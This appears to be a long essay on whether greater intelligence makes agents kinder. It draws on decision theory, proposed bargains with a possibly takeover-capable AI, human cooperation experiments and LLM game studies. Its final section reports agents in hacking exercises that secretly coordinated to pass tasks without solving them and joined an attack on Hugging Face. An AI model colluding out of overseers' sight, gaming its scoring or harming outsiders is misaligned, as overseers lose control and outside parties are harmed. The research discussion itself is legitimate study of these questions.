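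*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates the difference with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Anyone who answers C (cooperate) gives each of the other 19 players $2, and anyone who answers D (defect) gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D, so causal decision theory recommends D. If all twenty answer D, they get $5 each, but if all answer C, they get $38 each. If a player knows the others think just as she does, her answer is very good evidence of what theirs will be, even though it doesn't cause theirs, so evidential decision theory recommends C. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. When he tried a similar game on friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated.

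The correlation need not be perfect. Suppose each of two agents can keep a benefit or give the other a larger one, and whatever one does, the other is 80 percent likely to do the same. An agent that gives has an 80 percent chance of receiving a gift, and one that keeps has a 20 percent chance. Giving is therefore better if the gift is worth more than 5/3 of what the giver could have kept (1/(0.8 − 0.2) = 5/3).

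In another of Oesterheld's games, people can help only those below them, as under Good's rule. Each person on a long list can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. If nobody knows their place on the list, each can reason that the person above is in the same situation and will probably make the same choice. Each person can therefore expect to end up with $5 by giving but only $2 by keeping.

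Oesterheld then imagines the leader of a civilisation that discovers a much more primitive one. Advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources. But most civilisations hide, so the leader doesn't know whether a stronger one is out there. If civilisations reason alike, sparing the weaker one is evidence that stronger ones will spare the leader's own. This is one way to explain the payoff that puzzled Vinge's friends. Vinge had come close to this argument when he wrote that if humans could follow Good's rule, that might indicate how plausible such kindness is in our universe.

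The reasoning fails if people know their places on the list. The first person has nobody above her, so she keeps her $2. The second can predict this and keeps his, and so on down the list. A superintelligence would be better than anyone at finding out its place, so greater intelligence could remove a reason for kindness that a less well-informed agent would have had.

Oesterheld describes an "updateless" agent, which would still give because it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its position. Suppose someone tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they pay you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. It would also be kind at the top of the list, because it might have been lower down. But an agent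 that already knows it is at the top gains nothing by becoming updateless, so this protects the weak only if the agent was updateless from the start.

Oesterheld thinks that superrationality rarely matters on Earth, where people can usually reward and punish one another directly. It could matter far more in an infinite universe, or across many universes, because a vast number of agents might then reason alike. He argues that they would all do best by pursuing the same weighted sum of their goals, each in its own region. For example, an agent that cares only about reducing suffering might have little left to reduce nearby. It could advance its own goal by 1 unit, or it could create a society that makes interesting art and advance the goals of distant art lovers by 100 units. If it creates the society, its choice is evidence that art lovers elsewhere are reducing suffering in their own regions.

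This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that it should guide humans or early AIs, and probably doubts it for advanced superintelligences too. Agents may be correlated mainly with others that share their values, and they gain nothing by compromising with those agents, who already want the same things. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, the idea is not currently one of the center's research priorities.

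### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, brings together simulators, older civilisations and correlated choices. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the agent or agents whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, which might be simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways one could. For example, we may be living in a simulation, or the universe may be infinite, in which case it would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

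The host could influence places it cannot reach. It might predict how a distant AI will behave and use that prediction to decide how to treat something the AI cares about in the host's own region. An AI that understood this would have a reason to do what the host wanted, even if the two never communicated. If the host's members cooperate, their agreements might amount to cosmic norms. Bostrom argues that we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms and to build AI that becomes a "good cosmic citizen". A superintelligence would also be better than we are at working out what the norms require.

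The norms might not favour humans. Bostrom warns against caring only about humans and other life on Earth. He lists several ways the norms might weigh different interests, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of free energy, and does not claim to know which applies. If most of the host's members are AIs that escaped their makers' control and all ended up with the same goal, they may prefer that we lose control of our AIs. If escaped AIs tend to have rival goals that always require more resources, the host may prefer that we keep control, because human goals are easier to satisfy. Bostrom thinks, for example, that we would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 percent chance of a hundred.

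He also allows that some prudential reasons for obeying the norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have. This is the same problem that Oesterheld lists first. *What can we say about the cosmic host* also criticises the idea for resting on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether advanced minds come to think alike. A superintelligence that shared these doubts would have little idea what the host wanted from it.

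### Could humans make a bargain?

According to Soares, a superrational agent cooperates only when that gets it more of what it wants. In a single prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, such an agent defects, since nothing it does will change the rock's move. Soares therefore thinks some people misunderstand superrationality when they infer from it that superintelligences would be friendly to us.

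People who release an AI without knowing what it will do later are much like the rock. If they guess that it has a 50 percent chance of sharing the universe with them and decide to take the risk, they might just as readily release a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and that AI would keep everything. To strike a real bargain, they would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it would keep its word. Soares argues that anyone who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead.

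*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people could not rely on a deal made while they could still shut the AI down, because the AI probably wouldn't value promises for their own sake. *Honorable AI* nevertheless proposes asking an AI to block all rival projects for 1,000 years and then leave humans half of the universe. This could work only with an AI that does value its word, and such an AI would keep the deal even if it feared no one stronger. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes much smaller deals. An AI that dislikes gambles might choose a safe payment, perhaps as little as 10 cents a day, over a rebellion with a significant chance of failure. But such a deal would not restrain an AI that is sure to win.

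Matolcsi thinks people could make a useful promise to an AI even if they cannot read its mind. They would promise that if humans ever build a superintelligence that serves them and settle much of the universe, they will run many simulations in which a young AI takes over. To pass, the AI would have to prevent the creation of dangerous rivals and then alter its own code so that it never harmed humans and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to do this before trying to find out whether its world was real. If it passed, the humans would reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets.

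An AI in the real world would face the same choice without knowing that its world was real. By sparing Earth, it would give up one planet for a chance of getting ten. If it counts only real planets, it loses nothing by giving up a simulated one. Ignoring testers who want the opposite, it should therefore accept when the chance of being in such a test is above 1 in 11. Matolcsi would ask more of an AI that wanted only to survive. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that served humans. He would give it a 50 percent chance if it only spared Earth, and at most 25 percent if it harmed people unnecessarily.

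Soares had already discussed a similar proposal and, according to Matolcsi, grudgingly agreed that it might work. Soares worried, among other things, that humans might succeed in too few worlds to trade for the survival of the rest. If success required 75 coin tosses to all land the right way, it would happen in about 1 world in 4 × 10^22, and the survivors could not obtain even one star for the others by trading everything they had. Matolcsi doesn't believe that our chances are so low, and sees no reason to calculate them from today rather than from 200 years ago. Soares also doubted that survivors could guess what a distant AI wanted. In the simulations they would not have to guess, because they could let the AI use its planets as it liked, short of torturing anyone.

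Survivors might also prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that a few willing people could supply the planets, and says that he intends to be one of them. But the survivors would already be safe when the time came to hand the planets over, and doing so would not cause any AI in a less fortunate world to behave better. Under causal decision theory, they should therefore keep the planets. They would hand them over only if they valued their promise for its own sake, or if they reasoned evidentially or updatelessly. To accept the offer, an AI would have to predict that they would hand the planets over.

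Matolcsi published his proposal partly so that a future AI might read it and take the promise seriously. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addresses such an AI directly and lists instrumental reasons not to exterminate humanity.

### Who would be safe?

These arguments help the weak only if some stronger party will reward kindness to them. People living under an AI could offer it nothing themselves, but more fortunate humans elsewhere might make it an offer on their behalf, and those humans would decide what to reward. Matolcsi would give the AI 10 planets if it left people alone, but only 2 if it killed everyone and ran copies of their minds on computers. An AI that accepted such an offer would have no reason to spare chimpanzees unless it expected the humans making it to want chimpanzees spared too.

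Superrationality is even more selective. Oesterheld concludes that a superrational agent gains only by helping other superrational agents. This excludes young children, animals and any adult who follows causal decision theory, as he thinks most philosophers do. The agent might still help those excluded for the sake of distant superrational agents that care about them. Oesterheld cares about them too, but says this concern comes from his values, not his decision theory.

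He illustrates the difference with twenty sadists who play Hofstadter's game, where the prize is time to torture a slave instead of money. If they reason alike, each does best to cooperate, and the total amount of torture rises. The slaves have nothing to offer, and none of the players cares what happens to them.

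## Have smarter or more powerful people been kinder?

Nobody has yet seen how a superintelligence treats weaker beings, but we can look at how people of differing intelligence and power behave. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Superintelligence is Benevolence" among the objections to worrying about AI. Evidence that more intelligent people cooperate more gives this objection some support. But a superintelligence would also be very powerful, and power seems to affect people quite differently.

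### Intelligence and cooperation

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, gathered 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at universities between 1959 and 2003. He compared the rate of cooperation in each experiment with the school's average score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in their school's average. Jones suggests that more intelligent groups are more patient and perceptive, qualities that the political scientist Robert Axelrod thought would lead players to cooperate. But schools with high scores may also differ from others in wealth, or in how well their students know one another.

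Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, avoided much of this problem by forming the groups themselves. They tested students' abstract reasoning by having them complete visual patterns. Two days later, high scorers played repeated games with other high scorers, and low scorers with other low scorers, without knowing how the researchers had grouped them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 48 points each and two defectors got 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. Each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

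The two groups cooperated about equally often at first, but by the end high scorers cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time and low scorers only about 40 percent. Proto and colleagues trace much of the gap to mistakes. Low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but lost them more later. In games where breaking a successful arrangement brought no gain even in the short term, the two groups kept to it equally well. High scorers answered defection with defection at least as often as low scorers did, so they were not more forgiving.

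### When the game may end soon

Proto and colleagues also ran the experiment with only a 50 percent chance of another round. This helps separate strategic skill from kindness, because a kind player cares about a partner however long the match is likely to last. Cooperation was similarly low in both groups, except that it rose in one of the four high-scoring sessions. Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent players do not cooperate unconditionally.

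The threat of permanent defection could sustain cooperation in either version, because the minimum discount factor under the earlier condition for repeated games is only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. But cooperation is riskier when the match is likely to be short. To show this, the table compares a player who always defects with a conditional cooperator, who cooperates until the partner defects. It gives each strategy's average points per round, weighting each round by the chance of reaching it.

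| Chance of another round | Player's strategy | Partner is a conditional cooperator | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Conditional cooperation | 48 | 21.75 |
| 75% | Always defect | 31.25 | 25 |
| 50% | Conditional cooperation | 48 | 18.5 |
| 50% | Always defect | 37.5 | 25 |

If everyone uses one of these two strategies and the chance of another round is 75 percent, conditional cooperation earns more points than the other strategy when more than about 16 percent of partners are conditional cooperators. At a 50 percent chance, that threshold rises to about 38 percent. Players who care only about their own points therefore need to trust their partners much more to cooperate in the shorter game.

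A little kindness would make cooperation easier. A player who expects the partner to cooperate gives up 2 points by cooperating too, while the partner gains 36, and would do so even in a single round if they valued the partner's points at more than 1/18 of their own. If the partner defects, a player who cooperates gives up 13 points and the partner gains 25, so the threshold rises to 13/25. The low cooperation in the shorter game may be due more to fear of defection than to indifference, but it isn't evidence that high scorers cared more about their partners than low scorers did. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups were about equally likely to agree that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

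Proto and colleagues also grouped other players by agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, which includes trust and altruism. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more at the start, but the difference became small as players gained experience. Intelligence, by contrast, affected how well players learned to keep cooperation going.

Later experiments support the main result. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested 214 people in Heidelberg. As before, high scorers reached almost full cooperation among themselves, and test scores did not predict anyone's first move. In mixed groups, low scorers learned to cooperate more and earned more than they did among themselves, while high scorers earned less and were less willing to cooperate again after a partner defected.

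*Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) grouped 256 people by how consistently they chose between gambles, a measure only mildly correlated with intelligence. The most consistent quarter came to cooperate nearly 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the rest, mainly because they made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies. Both of these experiments used a 75 percent chance of another round, so the evidence that the advantage of intelligence disappears in shorter games comes from a few sessions of the original experiment, one of which was an exception.

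### Knowing that the other player is less intelligent

The players in these experiments did not know who was more intelligent, but a superintelligence would know. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) had 100 people play the same prisoner's dilemma. Some saw their own reasoning score and their partner's approximate score. Players who knew they had the higher score cooperated in the first round about 12.5 percentage points less often than higher-scoring players who saw no scores. As a result, their partners earned less in the first round, but they earned no more themselves.

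Lambrecht and colleagues interpret this as distrust. The high scorers may have doubted that their partners understood the game well enough to cooperate. Doubting their partners' understanding is different from not caring about them, but the partners still lost points.

Other participants played a game in which two players must agree on one of two outcomes, each better for one of them. When the less favoured player would get 25 points and the other 48, players who knew they had the higher intelligence score pushed harder for their own preference. When the less favoured player would get only 12, higher scorers tended to concede. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that higher scorers were discouraged from insisting because lower scorers then had more reason to resist. This looks like instrumental cooperation that depends on the less intelligent player's ability to refuse.

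### Power and selfishness

In all these games, each player could hurt the other equally. In real life, it is hard to tell whether power makes people selfish, because selfish people may be more eager for it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by appointing leaders. Leaders decided how much money they and their followers would get, and for every 5 units a leader gained by taking more, the followers lost 6. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders took more at their followers' expense when they had more followers or more ways to divide the money.

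A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over several decisions. Bendahan and colleagues had asked the participants what a responsible leader should do. Leaders who scored high on a personality measure of honesty made fewer selfish decisions at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power, which was strongest in leaders with high testosterone.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same design with 177 student leaders and only partly confirmed these results. Leaders behaved more selfishly when they had four ways to divide the money instead of three, but there was only suggestive evidence that having three followers instead of one made them more selfish. Many earlier experiments had just asked people to recall a time when they had power. Giurge and colleagues warn that this may hint at how the researchers expect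 people to behave, so those experiments provide weaker evidence.

The effect of having more options may not show that power changes people's character. The fourth option raised the most a leader could earn from €13.50 to €18.50, and it could leave a follower with as little as €0.50. Some leaders may have wanted that much all along and taken it once they could. It makes no difference to the followers whether power makes people worse or only lets them do what they already wanted, and the same would be true of people living under a superintelligence.

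The leaders may still have cared about their followers. Someone who values other people's money at 80 percent of their own would still choose to take 5 units when doing so costs others 6. In an experiment by Handgraaf and others, cited by Giurge and colleagues, power made people more selfish, but less so when the other person was completely powerless. Self-interest cannot easily explain this, because a completely powerless person is the safest to exploit, but a sense of responsibility for helpless people could.

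### Has reasoning made history less violent?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries, partly because people have learned to reason better. Homicide rates in western Europe fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. In Pinker's view, people who think abstractly can imagine themselves in someone else's place and see a feud as a problem to solve. He noted that scores on intelligence tests rose through the twentieth century, especially on questions that require abstract thought. He also cited Jones's results and a study of truck drivers, in which those with higher scores were more likely to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

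Pinker borrowed the image of an "escalator of reason" from Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer thinks concern for others began as an evolved tendency to care for relatives and allies. But people who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it is good for me" persuades nobody else. So they look for reasons that others can accept, and then find it hard to explain why those reasons should apply only within their own tribe, nation or even species. Singer thinks this is why moral concern has widened over time.

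Pinker also credits strong states, which punish killers, and trade, which makes other people more useful alive than dead. These give people instrumental reasons to behave well, which a superintelligence might not share. Since states, trade and schooling grew together, we can't tell from history how much of the decline in violence came from better reasoning.

European colonial conquest is evidence about power more than intelligence. The conquerors had better ships and weapons, but this does not mean they were individually more intelligent than the people they conquered. British ships carried more than three million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. From 1885, King Leopold II of Belgium ran a system of forced labour in the Congo, and historians think millions of people may have died under it.

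Both cases also offer some support for Singer. Campaigners in Britain argued against the slave trade on behalf of people they would never meet, and the navy later spent decades suppressing it. An international campaign helped force Leopold to give up the Congo in 1908. But concern for the victims led to effective action only after enormous harm had been done. The victims also fought for themselves, most successfully in Haiti, where enslaved people overthrew their masters. If a superintelligence became kinder as slowly, humans might not survive long enough to benefit and might be unable to fight back.

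### How people treat animals

Farmed animals are in a position more like the one humans would be in under a superintelligence, because people greatly exceed them in both intelligence and power. According to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for meat each year, or roughly ten for every person alive. About nine tenths of them are chickens. The number slaughtered each year has grown about tenfold since the early 1960s, while the human population has less than tripled.

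Concern for animals grew over the same period. Philosophers, including Singer, argued that animal suffering matters, and many governments passed laws to protect animals. The European Union, for example, has banned the barren cages in which farmers used to keep laying hens. Yet people were killing far more animals than before, because the human population had grown, people had become richer, and farmers had found cheaper ways to produce meat.

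Few people who buy chicken want chickens to suffer. Many would say they care about animals, and some spend a lot on a dog or a cat. But their concern for chickens is usually too weak to outweigh a small saving on food. A superintelligence that cared about humans to a similar degree might also keep a few as pets and treat the rest as a resource.

Someone who shares Singer's view could reply that moral progress is unfinished, and that people may give up factory farming once they have thought about it more or can buy cheap substitutes. That may well happen, but the most intelligent species on Earth would still have harmed weaker animals on a vast scale for generations first.

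### From people to other minds

*Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a LessWrong post about Jones's results, objects that his sample includes only humans and so is no evidence about AI or aliens, which do not share our motivations. It adds that university students are a narrow sample even of humanity. The experiments also cover a narrow range of intelligence: in Heidelberg, the less intelligent players had IQs between 76 and 106, and the more intelligent ones between 102 and 127. The gap between any of them and a superintelligence would be far larger, and a trend within such a small range might stop or reverse beyond it.

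Part of the result depends on the game and not on human nature, so "nothing" is a little too strong. Any agent that plans well should be able to see that a quick gain can ruin a profitable partnership, whatever it wants the profits for. We can therefore expect many kinds of intelligent minds to cooperate with partners who can reward and punish them, though humans might be too weak to do this to a superintelligence.

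People sometimes avoid taking advantage of others who are helpless, as Handgraaf's participants did to some extent. Human nature probably matters a great deal here, because we evolved to raise helpless children and to live in groups where a reputation for cruelty did a person harm. Singer's account also starts from an inherited concern for those close to us, which reasoning then extends to strangers. A mind without that concern would have nothing to extend, unless reason alone could supply it.

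## Are more capable AI models more cooperative?

Language models learned from the writing of people who raised children and lived in tribes, though the models never had to do either themselves. They are also easier to test than people, because researchers can run the same game thousands of times, compare weak models with strong ones, and switch some abilities on and off. Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma or public goods games.

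### Twenty-five models and 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma. The models made 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told the number in the instructions. The options had neutral letters as labels, so the word "cooperate" could not influence a model's choice. Sixteen models, most of them smaller, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents. The other nine, all leading models, played only scripted opponents, such as one that always defects and "tit-for-tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

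The models were about equally good at strategy. Their scores for coordinating with another player ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. The coefficient was 0.11 for strategic depth, or skill at reasoning about what others will do. But in the ten games that test cooperation, the models cooperated at rates ranging from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

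The table gives the rates for three developers, with older models first.

| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
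| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 70.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Cooperation rates didn't consistently rise or fall with ability across developers. Among smaller models, newer generations cooperated less at OpenAI and more at Google, but larger models didn't follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Within a single generation, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude 4.5, larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. This is probably because developers train their models differently, but we can't tell from the data which part of the training matters.

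The gap between small and large models is partly due to their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent had defected, so its overall rate depended heavily on its opponents' behavior. Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents had cooperated in only 50 percent. After the first round, Opus cooperated 68 percent of the time and Haiku 37 percent. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of opponents and responded as it did to its own, it would have cooperated about 51 percent of the time, which would close nearly half of the gap. The models caused some of the difference in opponents' behavior themselves, because tit-for-tat responds to defection by defecting. More cooperative opponents would have done little to raise GPT-5 Nano's rate, since it cooperated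 only 2.1 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated.

The newest models in this comparison are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison does not include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, which appear in later experiments.

### What models do in the last round

In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a player for defecting in the last round. If both players are selfish and know when the game ends, they will defect in round ten regardless of earlier play. Cooperating in round nine then earns nothing later, so they will defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. People don't follow this reasoning, called backward induction, all the way, but their cooperation rate usually falls to between 10 and 20 percent in the last round. A model that cooperated only for gain should defect in the last round, while one that valued cooperation itself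 might still cooperate.

From round nine to round ten, the cooperation rate fell from 54.1 percent to zero for Gemini 3 Pro, from 30.4 percent to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 47.1 to 1.5 percent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, from 55.6 to 56.9 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 58.9 percent. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9 to 32.2 percent, so models from the same developer also differed.

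Affonso suggests that the steadier Claude models treat cooperation as something like a final goal, and that the Gemini models build trust and then exploit it. But he cautions that the Claude models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to these choices. A player that ignores the end of a game behaves just like one that notices it and stays loyal. A model may also have learned that people like to see it cooperate. The evidence on the leading models is more limited, because they played each combination of game and opponent only once.

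*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also looked at the last round. In this later experiment, models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. Before the game, the models were told whether the opponent had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. The opponent then followed either a generous script, which always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating while taking more for itself. After each round, the models were also shown a picture of the opponent's face.

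Against generous opponents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the opponent had a good reputation, although the Gemini 3 models Affonso tested had never cooperated in a last round. Last-round behaviour is therefore not a fixed trait of a model, and a few words about the opponent's character may have been enough to change it.

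De Melo and colleagues had run the same experiment on three older models that do not reason at length before they answer. These cooperated between 43 and 57 percent of the time, and the three newer ones between 52 and 57 percent. The newer models were about as cooperative overall, but they cooperated far more often with generous opponents (91.2 percent of the time) than with extortionate ones (17.7 percent).

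The newer models also understood the game better. In a "harmony game", where even a selfish player does best by cooperating, the older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, while the newer ones always did. Confusion, rather than kindness or greed, may therefore explain some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

In a typical public goods game, four players start with 10 tokens each, and every token a player contributes gives each of the four players half a token. If everyone contributes everything, they each end up with 20. If one player keeps everything while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 25 and the others with 15. If nobody contributes, they all keep their 10.

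*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared GPT-4o with o1, which reasons step by step before it answers. Reasoning made models less cooperative and less willing to punish others for breaking norms. In repeated public goods games, groups of four that included o1 cooperated less and earned less than groups without it. The free-riding in *Corrupted by Reasoning* fits this pattern.

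These results seem to support the view that clearer thinking makes agents more selfish, though GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than whether they reason. Affonso ran two models with and without extended reasoning and found little difference in how often they cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time with extended reasoning and 39.8 percent without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 percent of the time with it and 28.5 percent without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model V3.

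Reasoning may harm cooperation more when a model has a long history to reason about. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven openly available models play four games for up to 500 rounds. They told the models to aim for a high long-term total score and said that another round was very likely to follow. They varied the number of past rounds the models could see from none to 80. With no memory, most models defected most of the time. With a memory of one or two rounds, cooperation usually rose sharply. Longer memories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more.

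In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time with a memory of two rounds but only 20.6 percent with a memory of 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in that game when it had any memory. But in the public goods game, the larger model's cooperation fell from 75.4 to 4.0 percent with longer memory, so greater size did not reliably prevent the decline.

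Liu and colleagues traced the decline to what the models remembered. In one game, they replaced 78 of the 80 remembered rounds with invented records of cooperation, and the models became much more cooperative again. Reasoning often made the problem worse, because the models went over past defections and used them to justify new ones. In the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation most, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time without reasoning and 6.9 percent of the time with it.

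The models hurt themselves too, so "greed" is not quite the right word for this. As Gemma 3 12B's memory grew from two rounds to 80, its cooperation rate in a game of trust fell from 51.2 percent to 9.5 percent, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. A shrewder player would have done better without being any kinder, because a patient selfish player has good reason to forgive a mistake and return to cooperation when another round is very likely.

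The researchers also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With the longest memory, the model's rate of cooperation rose from half to nearly 100 percent in that game, and from 34.8 to 100 percent in the game of trust, which was not in its training. But 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

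How often a model cooperates depends as much on the set-up of the game as on the model. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9 percent of the time in Affonso's games, where it knew when the game would end and met many kinds of opponent. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, it played copies of itself without knowing when the game would end, and it cooperated almost always if it had any memory of earlier rounds.

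### Telling motives apart

A model might give up some of its own reward to increase another model's because it cares about the other model, expects a favour in return, or thinks the other model will use the reward for a goal they share. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder explain that we cannot identify the motive from this behaviour alone, and that the motive affects what the model will do next. A model that cares about its copies will still help one whose interests conflict with its own, while a model that helps copies only because they share its goals will not help in that case.

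Perrault and Wilder placed models in a simulated world where each running copy earned credits by completing tasks. Each copy lost 10 credits every round and shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. In one choice, a model with 9 credits could earn 1 more and survive with a balance of zero, or earn nothing and shut down so that another model received 100.

They then changed one condition at a time. Normally, the other model would not find out what the first had chosen, but in some runs they told the model that future partners would see its decisions. This should make a model more generous if it wants a good reputation, but not if it only cares about others. They also let models give up tasks they preferred so that the other model could have more of the tasks it preferred, assuming that a pleasant task is less useful than credits for pursuing other goals. Finally, they described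 the other model as either a "continuation" or a "fork" of the current instance. Both would start with the same memory of the conversation, so a model would have no reason to expect more gain from treating them differently.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, but valued credits for other models less. It usually agreed to shut down if its continuation would get 10,000 credits, but almost never if a fork would get them. When its choices were public, it gave others more credits and more of their preferred tasks. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it cares about instances it treats as close to itself, and cooperates with others mainly for gain. GLM 5.3, a model from another developer, also showed a mix of concern for others and for its reputation.

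Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own and would shut down to keep another model running. Making its choices public had little effect, so Perrault and Wilder attribute most of its cooperation to something other than expected gain.

These motives may be shallow. Sol's willingness to sacrifice itself nearly vanished when one word changed. When the researchers told the models that this was an evaluation that would be run many times and scored by a model's average credits, Sol and GLM became less cooperative with almost everyone, and Fable began to favour its own copies over other models. In 19 percent of ordinary runs, GLM's reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test or a simulation. Perrault and Wilder do not expect their results to predict behaviour elsewhere. They think developers will give future models more settled dispositions, because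 agents that work independently will need them, and that experiments like these will then reveal more.

### Loyalty to peers and harm to outsiders

The other players in these experiments were models or scripts, and agents that are generous to one another can still be dangerous to everyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises that each was supposed to do alone. The exercises' designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way. About 1,200 agents, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, mostly to find ways to pass without solving their tasks. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to learn how their work would be scored.

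In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, describe an extensive division of labour among agents. An early agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. During the attack, agents specialised in different "lanes", and other coordinators assigned newcomers to them. The agents also developed rules for who owned a piece of work, when others should hold off and how to veto a plan. The rules did not always work. For example, one agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

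Some agents ran experiments for the group even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent agreed to take part and then tried to delay, but went ahead after another told it to keep its promise because the result would save hundreds of others. In their private reasoning, several agents described such help as altruistic, and one wrote, "We should obey collective."

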